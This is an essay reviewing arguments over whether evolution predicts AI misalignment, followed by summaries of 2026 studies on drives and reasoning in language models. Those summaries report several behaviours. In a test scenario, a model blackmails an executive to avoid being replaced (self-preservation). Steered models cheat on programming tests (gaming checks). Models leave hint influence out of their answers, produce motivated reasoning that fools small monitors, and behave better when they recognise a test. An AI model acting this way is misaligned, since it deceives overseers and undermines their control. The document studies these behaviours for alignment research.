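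Selection may eventually reverse the decline in birth rates. Suppose one person in ten strongly wants children and has 2.2 on average, while everyone else has 1.8. If children always inherited this desire, half the population would have it after eleven generations, or roughly 300 years. People inherit such desires much less reliably, so the change would probably take much longer. Cannell expects something like this to happen without advanced AI, with the few people who pursue fitness most effectively coming to dominate.

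This would be a poor model for correcting an AI. In the example, people with one set of wishes about children gradually replace people with another, without anyone changing their mind. An AI developer who discovered a flaw in a powerful system might not have 300 years to fix it.

### Does natural selection have a target?

Sotala thinks the first premise of the pessimistic argument is wrong, because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't itself the thing selected. He gives the example of a peppered moth breeder who likes pale moths.

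A breeder starts with 100 moths. Thirty-six have two copies of a gene variant for pale wings, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. He lets all the moths with two copies breed, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If every breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, each copy of the pale variant in the original population leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. The pale variant is therefore fitter. But the breeder was choosing moths for their pale wings, and it would be odd to say that he was choosing them for fitness, since the variant for any trait he chose would have come out fitter.

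Natural selection also favours different traits at different times. Pale peppered moths were once common in England because birds found them harder to see. When factory soot blackened the surroundings, dark moths survived better, and when the air became cleaner, pale ones did well again. Sotala argues that selection similarly favoured many different traits in human ancestors, including care for their children, sexual jealousy and perhaps an enjoyment of making art. People still have these traits. He therefore sees the human record as weak evidence that an AI trained to care about human values would keep caring about them as it became more capable.

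An exchange about a simulated mouse shows that whether a goal seems to have failed can depend on how the behaviour is described. Researchers trained a program to guide the mouse to some cheese, which was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Pessimists say the program failed to learn its trainers' goal. An optimist can reply that the program did what it had done throughout training, and that anyone who looked at what the researchers had rewarded, rather than what they intended, could have predicted this. The point about prediction is fair, but the program still failed to guide the mouse to the cheese.

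Another commenter replies to Sotala that the pessimistic argument doesn't need a single, unchanging target. Some drives, such as the urge to blink, specify behaviour almost completely. Others, such as curiosity and the fear of death, leave the reasoner to work out what to do. For nearly all of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same drives eventually learned enough to eradicate smallpox, which required factories, vaccines and international organisations. An AI could likewise start behaving in completely new ways while keeping the same drives.

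Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood the eradication of smallpox. If you had told them about magicians who destroyed a disease forever, they might have cheered, but that would be because they hated disease too. An AI that had learned to seek high ratings from its users might find equally novel ways to get them, which those users would have no reason to welcome.

The 2026 critic who called the evolution argument bad also objects that people have misunderstood what selection favours. The word "gene" can mean a particular stretch of DNA or an inherited unit that makes a difference to an organism's traits. The critic says only the second meaning is relevant, because an animal that filled its cells with extra copies of its DNA would waste resources and leave no more descendants. The critic argues that most people do want their genes to spread in this second sense, because they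 want there to be future people who resemble them, and concludes that humans are partly aligned with selection.

This is true of many parents, but selection favours variants that leave more copies than their rivals, not resemblance in general. Hardly anyone wants to outnumber their rivals with copies of themselves. TechneMarke is repelled by the thought of a humanity made up entirely of copies of himself, and most people would probably feel the same about copies of themselves.

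Soares agrees with the critic that evolution can't want anything, but doesn't find this comforting, because an AI might one day decide that people's wishes are too muddled to count as goals either.

The debate with Cannell persuaded TechneMarke to restate the argument without giving evolution any goals. A search program can reliably find computer chip layouts with short delays without having any preferences about the future of the world. In TechneMarke's terms, a reasoner is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected it for one thing and it pursues another. It is "values-misaligned" if an agent made it and it then acts against that agent's goals. Humans are selection-misaligned with the process that produced them, but they can't be values-misaligned with it, because natural selection isn't an agent and has no values.

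This seems to settle whether evolution has a goal, at least for this argument. Standard AI training methods also have no goals of their own, but developers do, so an AI could be misaligned in both senses at once. The human case is evidence only about the first kind, though that could easily lead to the second.

Even the 2026 critic accepts a weak version of the argument, in which evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a reasoner that pursues something else. But the critic denies that evolution shows much more, in particular how often this happens or how serious the difference is likely to be.

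### Judging by the species

Cannell accepts that individual people don't maximise their fitness, but he thinks this is irrelevant because evolution tries many variations, most of which fail, and in many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce. He judges the outcome by the whole species. People have spent roughly the last 10,000 years reshaping the world to suit their own desires. If those desires had seriously conflicted with fitness, there should be few humans now. There are billions, so he concludes that any misalignment had little effect.

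But population size is a questionable measure of what selection favours. A gene succeeds when it becomes more common relative to its rivals. If every family doubled in size, the population would grow, but no gene's share would change. Selection can even make a population less productive. Sotala describes bushes that bear a lot of fruit until some evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The taller plants take over, but once all the plants have trunks, they shade one another and each produces less fruit than the bushes did.

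The growth in population shows that people have become extremely good at staying alive and keeping their children alive. Parents wanted their children to survive, and better food and medicine helped them achieve this. This is probably the best evidence that an evolved goal, care for children, has held up under a huge increase in ability. Care for children is only a proxy for fitness, but anyone hoping to give an AI a lasting concern for people might be delighted with a proxy that worked so well.

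TechneMarke has a different objection. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, so people would have developed technology whatever they wanted, and one of its early effects was a larger population. To learn what people really want, we should look at what they do once they no longer need more power. An AI with strange goals might also begin by building power stations and laboratories, and people could live very well while it did so.

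Cannell replies that this assumes what it is trying to prove. The collapse in human fitness hasn't happened, and he wants to judge only by what has happened. TechneMarke answers that people's present intentions are also evidence. Some people already hope for a future in which DNA no longer matters, and it should surprise no one if they bring it about once they have the power.

Byrnes adds that history so far fits many criteria for what selection favoured equally well. It might have favoured copies of genes in actual DNA molecules, or copies of the same information in any form. Until now, anything that produced one has also produced the other. If people ever move their minds into computers, the outcome could be a total failure by the first criterion and a triumph by the second. AI developers face the same uncertainty when a system's good behaviour in training fits more than one goal.

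Cannell and Soares disagree partly about what counts as success. Soares separately considers whether a future would be good if an AI valued human welfare the way people value fitness. Such an AI would care about many things that usually go along with human welfare, and might make people much better off for a long time. Later it might find something that satisfied its goals without helping anyone, as contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children. Cannell describes the first period and Soares worries about the second, so the current size of the human population can't show which of them is right.

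Cannell's argument also depends on there being many AI systems. In a large population, individual errors can cancel out, so the population may be well aligned even if almost none of its members are. He admits that this protection disappears if the first sufficiently capable AI suddenly takes over, which he compares to one medieval person gaining magical powers and remaking the world. He gives a 50–90% chance that the result would still score reasonably well on fitness, and concedes that this leaves a high risk of disaster. Even with many systems, errors shared by all copies of one model wouldn't cancel out.

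The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who proposed copying nature's solution to alignment, also judges success across many animals, but stresses how many failures it took. Early animals that learned from rewards had to inherit some way of telling what was good for them. An animal that found it rewarding to swim towards predators would have learned to do so more effectively and been eaten. Miller thinks quadrillions of animals have lived, and often died, with bad rewards, and that we see only the descendants of those with better ones.

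Because the survivors have separate drives for separate problems, he suggests dividing AI alignment in the same way. Getting a household robot to look after children safely may need a very different solution from getting an AI system to share electricity with people.

Byrnes thinks the number of failures is no evidence of how hard alignment is, because evolution solves every problem by enormous amounts of trial and error, including problems an engineer would find easy. He is right, but this doesn't undermine Miller's warning that people may get only a few attempts with powerful AI, and that a method that relied on quadrillions would be useless to them even if it eventually produced excellent results.

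### Does training resemble selection?

Even if people have completely abandoned fitness, this is evidence about AI only if training would produce the same result. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that human values are almost totally misaligned with fitness but argues that this happened for reasons that don't apply to AI.

Pope starts with an animal that learns throughout its life. When it dies, nearly everything it learned is lost. Selection slightly changes the next generation's genes, and the next animal starts again. Pope conservatively assumes that a human brain updates itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation, this comes to about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution.

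For most of history, this learning couldn't build up from one generation to the next. Culture changed that, because people could teach their children what they knew. Pope calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns becomes part of the culture. Human abilities therefore rose suddenly without any sudden improvement in the brain.

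AI developers don't waste learning on this scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model directly and keep the result. Pope says that to repeat evolution's mistake, they would have to build a learner whose own training signal had nothing to do with human values, give it about a billion times more learning than they used to design it, and then let it run without supervision. He therefore thinks AI developers can learn little from that mistake.

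Pope also describes ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same kind of system, which turned out differently because they learned from different experiences. A modern brain learns from birth in the modern world, whereas the pessimistic argument treats people as a system that was trained on the savannah and then released into a world of supermarkets and contraception.

This is a serious problem for one use of the comparison, because a person who grew up with ice cream and loves it isn't an example of a system that had finished training before it met something new. But the innate drives that trained that person came from the old environment, so the example still shows that the same rewards can produce unexpected goals when a learner's surroundings change.

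The 2026 critic also argues that people's lack of fitness as a goal isn't very surprising. Selection changes genomes, and a genome can hardly make such an abstract concept into every adult's goal. AI developers, by contrast, adjust the trained network itself. The critic compares evolution's task to aligning an AI by choosing only its architecture and a few settings, which nobody is trying to do.

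Sotala thinks developers have another advantage, because they can train an AI for one constant goal from the beginning, while what selection favoured kept changing. TechneMarke describes AI research as a less orderly process in which people keep ideas that make a system do something impressive, adjust the system so that it does something useful, and patch whatever goes noticeably wrong. This might produce a system that shared their real values if it went on forever, but it might produce a very powerful system that didn't share them well before then.

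Byrnes objects to a different part of Pope's argument, his account of culture, which deals mainly with passing ideas on. Byrnes says progress requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense, discard the rest and build on what they kept the next day.

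Byrnes thinks an AI that could do all of this in any subject might go as far beyond present human knowledge as we have gone beyond the ancient Egyptians. It would then create its own unfamiliar situations, as people did when they invented contraception and video games. He didn't think the public AI models of the time could do this to any significant degree, but warned that this could soon change. If he is right, Pope has explained why human progress was so sudden without ruling out a different kind of sudden progress in AI.

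Pope thinks AI could advance rapidly by helping with AI research or by gathering its own training data, but he expects alignment to survive this fairly well. He lists eight methods of aligning AI, such as learning from people's ratings, and eleven technical advances that made models more capable. He doesn't expect any of the 88 combinations of a method and an advance to fail catastrophically, and he recommends that researchers test them.

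He is more worried about systems that repeatedly rewrite their own training data, since a model's values depend heavily on that data. Success in all 88 tests would probably not reassure Soares much, because he expects such methods to work until a system becomes much more generally capable. Improvements of the kind on Pope's list might never make a system that capable.

Some researchers defend evolution as a general guide to machine learning, and one lists several parallels. A species that adapts closely to one environment may do badly elsewhere, much as a model that fits its training examples too closely may do badly on new ones. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics often lose out to ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics, and models trained to withstand hostile inputs generally perform somewhat worse on other tasks.

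A sceptic replies that such parallels are easy to find in hindsight, and asks what evolution has helped anyone predict. By contrast, the brain inspired advances in AI, including image-processing networks loosely based on the visual cortex. The sceptic would rely on direct knowledge of AI systems where it is available, and would otherwise trust the brain more than evolution as a guide.

### A designer on the savannah

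Byrnes largely agrees with this sceptic. He thinks evolution is a poor comparison for AI development, and his review offers a fictional story in its place. In one version, a demigod called Ev designs humans on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, then thinks carefully about their drives. She makes injuries painful so that people will avoid them, and sugar pleasant, especially when people are hungry. She tests her design on the savannah, corrects some mistakes and leaves it to run.

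Ev chose every human drive, but she could hardly have predicted in detail how people behave today. She gave them an urge to explore their surroundings, and some satisfy it by exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Others avoid walking under ladders or care intensely about astrology. Some dislike the hunger or attention span she gave them and take drugs to change it.

In the story, Ev represents AI developers, a human lifetime represents the training of an AI, and adults represent trained systems. This avoids several objections to the original argument. Ev is a person, so she can have a goal. She designs the drives instead of finding them by killing off animals with bad ones. The learning that matters takes place within a lifetime, the level that Byrnes and Pope both consider more relevant to AI.

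The story doesn't show that the results must be terrible, because Ev would also find billions of people who love their children, avoid injuries and eat when they are hungry. The surprises would matter most if people had the power to remake the world and she had no way to correct them. Byrnes expects that developers will eventually let AI systems act and invent new technology without detailed human approval. A reader who thinks developers will keep checking and retraining their systems has reason to be more hopeful than he is. Byrnes attributes much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists to their different assumptions about supervision, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

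Learning within a lifetime can also look less alarming than evolution. One critic of the ice cream example says that people like ice cream simply because eating it is rewarding. But learners can also refuse a reward, like the person in Byrnes's example who won't try an addictive drug. Pope prefers the comparison with lifetime learning, but says only that it is more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low standard.

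The 2026 critic would drop such comparisons altogether. The critic says evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a system and observe how it behaves in situations that were not in its training. One commenter on the post agrees and wants people to drop the old arguments and collect evidence on how AI works.

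## Tests of drives and reasoning in language models

Researchers can test language models in ways they can't test a brain. They can read a model's internal state at every step, change it, and rerun the same conversation a hundred times. But we have to ask whether a language model has reasoning or drives before using such tests to decide whether its reasoning serves its drives or governs them.

### One set of weights

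A language model consists mainly of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next in the text a little more probable. Some representation of anger makes an angry customer's next sentence easier to predict, so a good predictor has to learn a lot about human motives.

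In post-training, developers turn the predictor into an assistant. They often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many models also learn at this stage to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) claims in its title that models can already reason after pretraining, and that later training teaches them when to do it.

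A language model processes descriptions of almost every human desire before developers reward it for anything. According to Byrnes, the brain develops in the opposite order, with innate drives at work before a baby has learned anything.

A person's hypothalamus and brainstem send rewards to the cortex throughout life, whereas a language model's reward usually comes from a separate program that runs only during training. Once people are using the model, the reward affects it only through the changes training made to its weights. The same weights produce the chain of thought, so a model that flatters a user and then solves an equation uses the same layers for both.

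A trained tendency to flatter is therefore more like a habit than hunger. It could still work like a drive if it favoured the same outcome in many situations and the model used reasoning to find ways to reach it.

### Emotion concepts that change behaviour

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) looked for something like emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotions, such as desperation or pride, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who felt it. As a model processes text, the state of each layer is a long list of numbers. To get a "vector" for desperation, the researchers averaged these lists over the stories about desperation and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They could then measure how strongly the vector was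 present in the model's state as it processed other text, or add some of the vector to that state, which is known as steering.

To test whether the vectors affected the model's preferences, the researchers had it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud old people of their savings scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated alternative from 50% to about 77%.

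Much of what a drive does is make an outcome more or less attractive. The vectors also changed what the model did to achieve its goals. In one test, Claude plays Alex, an assistant that reads a fictional company's email. Alex learns that a new AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair.

| Steering | How often the model blackmailed the executive |
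|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards desperate | 72% |
| Away from calm | 66% |
| Towards calm, or away from desperate | 0% |

The model's reasoning adapted to the state the researchers imposed. When they increased its desperation, it went through its options more and more urgently until it concluded a threat was its only chance of survival. When they reduced its nervousness, it blackmailed more often and wrote confident moral justifications for doing so. Very strong anger made it worse at blackmail, because it told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

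Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar effect on cheating. They gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that it couldn't pass honestly. The model cheated about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards desperation, and about 5% of the time when they steered it strongly away. In one task, it had to add up lists of numbers impossibly fast. The model steered towards desperation found that most of the test lists rose in equal steps, so it checked ten numbers in each list and applied a shortcut that would give wrong totals for many other lists. Its text showed no sign of the desperation that had made cheating more likely.

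These experiments support the view that the model's reasoning serves something like a drive, because when the researchers changed an internal state, the model's plans changed to suit it. But the state isn't much like hunger, which lasts until an animal eats, because the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current piece of text, including other characters' emotions. The researchers found no persistent activity that represented the assistant's own mood, though the model can still recover an earlier emotion by looking back at the text. They compare the assistant to a character in a novel that the model is writing. A novelist can invent a convincing blackmailer without wanting anything from the victim, but if the character has access to a real email account, the victim will receive the threat.

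The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, deny that these states function as emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. In their view, Claude's vectors only affect what it writes, as any other part of the context would. They also doubt that one consistent vector for each emotion is a sign of real emotion, because brain scans show that the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. A consistent vector for fear looks to them like a learned concept of fear.

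They are right that the study measured the model's output, not its attention or speed. But that means the study can't support their claim that the model's processing stays the same. Their claim that the vectors don't affect motivation is hard to reconcile with the Elo ratings, unless motivation means more than which outcomes the model chooses. Still, none of this makes Claude a good substitute for a brain, and Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether we can learn about animals' emotional computations from a model's.

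The model's preferences were much the same before and after post-training, except that the finished model was less willing to do harmful or unsafe tasks. Many of its preferences therefore probably came from human writing, and developers' rewards later corrected some of them.

### A workspace in the middle layers

A model might also contain something like a separate reasoner, even if the reasoner has no weights of its own. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces this idea by contrasting breathing, which the brain usually controls without our noticing, with a plan for where to shop, which we can describe and think over. According to global workspace theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a workspace shared by many specialised parts of the brain.

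Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for an equivalent in Claude. They estimated how a small change to the model's state at one layer would affect the words it might produce, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer],

where h is the list of numbers that represents the state and E is an average over positions in 1,000 texts. With J, they could translate a state into a list of words that the model was disposed to say, whether or not it ever said them. When they asked Claude to count to five and introspect deeply, it just counted to five. But its internal states also contained "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, along with words about thoughts and consciousness.

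When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. This is evidence of a division between automatic processing and something like deliberate thought. However, the division doesn't separate reasoning from drives, because in tests of misbehaviour the workspace contained "panic" as well as words about planning, such as "leverage" and "manipulation". The finding therefore doesn't show whether reasoning or drives control the model's behaviour.

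The likeness to the brain is also incomplete. In the theory, the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions, whereas a language model passes signals through its layers once for each token. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who have long worked on the theory, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and the Anthropic paper changed partly in response to their questions.

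Gurnee and colleagues also found signs that the model could recognise a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in its workspace during evaluations, and removing them could bring out malicious behaviour. A model's understanding of its situation can evidently restrain it, which supports the idea that reason can govern drives. But overseers can't rely on this restraint, because it may be strongest during the tests meant to reveal how the model behaves elsewhere.

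### Decisions before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide first and find their reasons afterwards, like the man in bed with his sore knee. The models had to decide whether to use a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. The researchers recorded each model's state just before it began writing its reasoning and trained a simple classifier to predict the decision from that state.

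The classifier scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of questions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. This alone doesn't show that the models had already decided, because some decisions are easy to predict from the question, such as using a weather service when asked for a forecast.

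The researchers therefore also changed the state. They took the average state before a decision to use a tool, μ₊, subtracted the average before a decision not to, μ₋, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state:

h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

A positive α pushes the model towards using a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The strongest push changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and whether the push was towards or away from using a tool. A push of similar size in an unrelated direction changed no decisions.

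In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available adjusted the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. After steering, it reasoned that the user wanted music and that it had only the volume tool, so it set the volume to 100. Qwen typically invented a justification in this way. On one set of questions, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had led Qwen to use a tool. In 53, Qwen had made up facts or guessed at what the user wanted, and in the other five it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it for a weak reason.

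On the same questions, steering led Qwen to use a tool 62% of the time when it reasoned first and only 29% of the time when it didn't. If reasoning governed the decision, we might expect it to make the model harder to steer. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers kept steering while the model wrote, so steering had more time to work on longer text. Many decisions also didn't change under steering. On those questions, GLM kept 89 of its 100 decisions to use a tool.

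*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar results for models' final answers. These could be predicted before the model did any reasoning, with scores above 0.9 on most tasks. When steering led to a wrong answer, the model sometimes supported it with false premises and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

Reasoning also does little to correct at least one bias in how models judge sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with reasoning switched on and off. In both modes, the models gave more weight to sources with plausible descriptions of their methods, but treated sources with impossible statistics almost exactly like those with valid ones, even though a person who checked the numbers would have noticed the difference.

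All three studies support the view that written reasoning often serves an inclination the model already has, but they don't show that it always does. Deciding whether to call a weather service takes little thought, whereas a model may have no settled answer before it starts a long proof.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Anyone supervising a model by reading its chain of thought needs to know whether the text mentions what influenced the model. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 test questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The method came from an earlier Anthropic study. According to Young, that study found that models acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time.

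In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. For each case, Young searched the chain of thought and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models' reasoning revealed the hint's influence much more often than their answers did. GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention the hint in any of its 819 answers, although related words appeared in its reasoning 93% of the time. The models were most likely to acknowledge deferring to a professor, which they mentioned in both their reasoning and their answer 59% of the time. When they used information they weren't supposed to have, they usually mentioned it only in their reasoning.

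The keyword search may make the reasoning look more candid than it was. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" could appear in a long discussion of almost any question. A model can also mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. Young suspects that the gap between reasoning and answer is a side effect of training that rewards only the answer, rather than a sign of deliberate deception.

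These results show what an overseer might miss, but not whether reasoning or a trained tendency produced the behaviour. Concealment can come from careful reasoning, just as a student who secretly copies from a neighbour may have thought carefully about how to pass.

Models can sometimes criticise their own reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes 13 answers in which people had confirmed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a blatantly illogical step. In a separate session, the same model flagged a step as illogical in all 13. The paper presents this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers, so it may just have been too quick to flag steps as illogical.

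### Finding reasons to break a rule

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested more directly whether reasoning serves a trained tendency. They used reinforcement learning to give a small model, Llama 3 8B, a tendency, and then gave it a "constitution", a set of written principles that required the opposite. In one version, they rewarded the model for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, the choice that McClure's volunteers faced in the scanner, while the constitution required it to recommend the larger one. In other versions, they rewarded patience, caution, risk-taking or compliance with harmful requests.

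As training went on, the models broke the constitution more often and found more ways to argue that they were following it. One model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs suggested that the larger payoff might not be needed in a year. Another argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so help fight racism. A larger AI model scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated by the desired conclusion). One of the researchers scored 50 examples by hand, and 46 of those scores were within one point of the larger model's.

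Of these studies, this one gives the clearest support to the view that reasoning serves drives, because the researchers created the tendencies themselves and opposite tendencies led to opposite arguments. The chains of thought may still have been accurate records of biased reasoning, just as the man waiting outside the gym really did think about Tony before he went home.

The design probably exaggerated the effect. In the main experiment, each model had to give the answer it thought was right before going through the constitution. This encouraged it to defend that answer. When the instructions told the models only to follow the constitution, they obeyed more often, although in most versions they still became less obedient with training. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on one small model, and rewarded the unwanted tendency in every training example. They wonder whether a real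 company's data would have a similar effect if perhaps 5% of the examples were bad. They suspect that models might reason less selectively on problems they can't solve without writing out the steps.

The biased arguments misled a monitor. Howe and Carroll asked a copy of Llama 3 8B without the extra training to check whether each answer followed the constitution. As training progressed, the reasoning more often led the monitor to approve an answer that it judged a violation when shown the answer alone. A more capable monitor was misled at most twice in 60 cases. However, AI companies often prefer small monitors because they are faster and cheaper, and a small monitor that is misled by an argument is unlikely to refer the case to a larger one.

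### When reasoning improves behaviour

Reasoning can also make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave several models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. For example, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models recommended what to do, either immediately or after writing up to 64 sentences of reasoning. Without reasoning, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Reasoning increased that share, and longer reasoning generally increased it more. The researchers cite earlier studies showing that people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

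The arguments in the reasoning may have had little to do with this result, even though it looks like reason overruling a temptation to deceive. The researchers had another AI model read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision, then predict the decision. The model correctly predicted 97% of the honest decisions but only 53% of the deceptive ones, which is about chance. The reasoning it read averaged nearly 1,000 words.

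Honest answers were also more stable than deceptive ones, which changed much more often when the researchers reworded a dilemma, generated the reasoning again or added random noise to the model's state. The researchers suggest that a model moves between possible answers as it writes, and that honest ones are easier to reach and harder to leave, as a ball rolling over bumpy ground is more likely to settle in a wide valley than in a shallow dip.

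If this explanation is right, reasoning helped because it gave an existing tendency towards honesty more chances to take effect. Reasoning would again be serving a disposition, though this time with a welcome result. Likewise, a model whose most stable tendency was to deceive might become less honest the longer it reasoned. The models were giving advice about someone else's raise, so the experiment doesn't show how they would behave with something of their own at stake.

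Gurnee and colleagues offer better evidence that principles can govern what a model does. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They didn't train it to behave differently during the task, but its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace while it worked, and when the researchers removed them, most of the improvement disappeared.

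This supports the view that reason governs behaviour, because what the model was ready to say about its conduct affected how it behaved. But the principles came from training and are stored in the same weights as everything else, so a sceptic could fairly call them a new disposition. In people, we can at least ask whether a principle's appeal depends on the hypothalamus, but it is harder to know what the equivalent question would be for a model.

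### How far a trained tendency spreads

Hunger can affect what a person does in a supermarket, a forest or a meeting. Similarly, some tendencies that language models learn in one setting also appear in very different ones. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a well-known case in which researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then said that humans should be enslaved and gave malicious advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

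Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour spreads widely but unevenly. They could partly predict, from a model's internal states before the narrow training, which questions it would answer badly afterwards, possibly because narrow training strengthens tendencies that were already present. They also varied the training schedule to try to get a model to learn the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but had no clear success.

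The kind of misbehaviour depends on the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate people's privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. This counts against the idea that such training just activates a general drive to do harm. According to the paper, the cause of the spread beyond the training task is unresolved because researchers have tested rival explanations on different models and data.

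Developers have most to fear from tendencies they reward by accident. A model that learns to cheat on programming tests gets a high score, so training may reinforce the cheating before anyone notices. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that learning to cheat could make a model strongly and consistently misaligned in other areas. They used the company's real programming environments but also trained the model on artificial documents.

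The post reports a different result for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it only looked for easy ways to succeed and didn't become more hostile or deceptive in general. That resembles a taste for sweetness more than a change of character. The artificial documents might explain why the results differ, since a model can learn from text what else cheaters tend to do, but the two experiments differed in other ways too. We can't learn much from either result about whether reasoning governs such a tendency or serves it. For now, a developer who discovers that training has rewarded cheating can't assume the problem is confined to programming.
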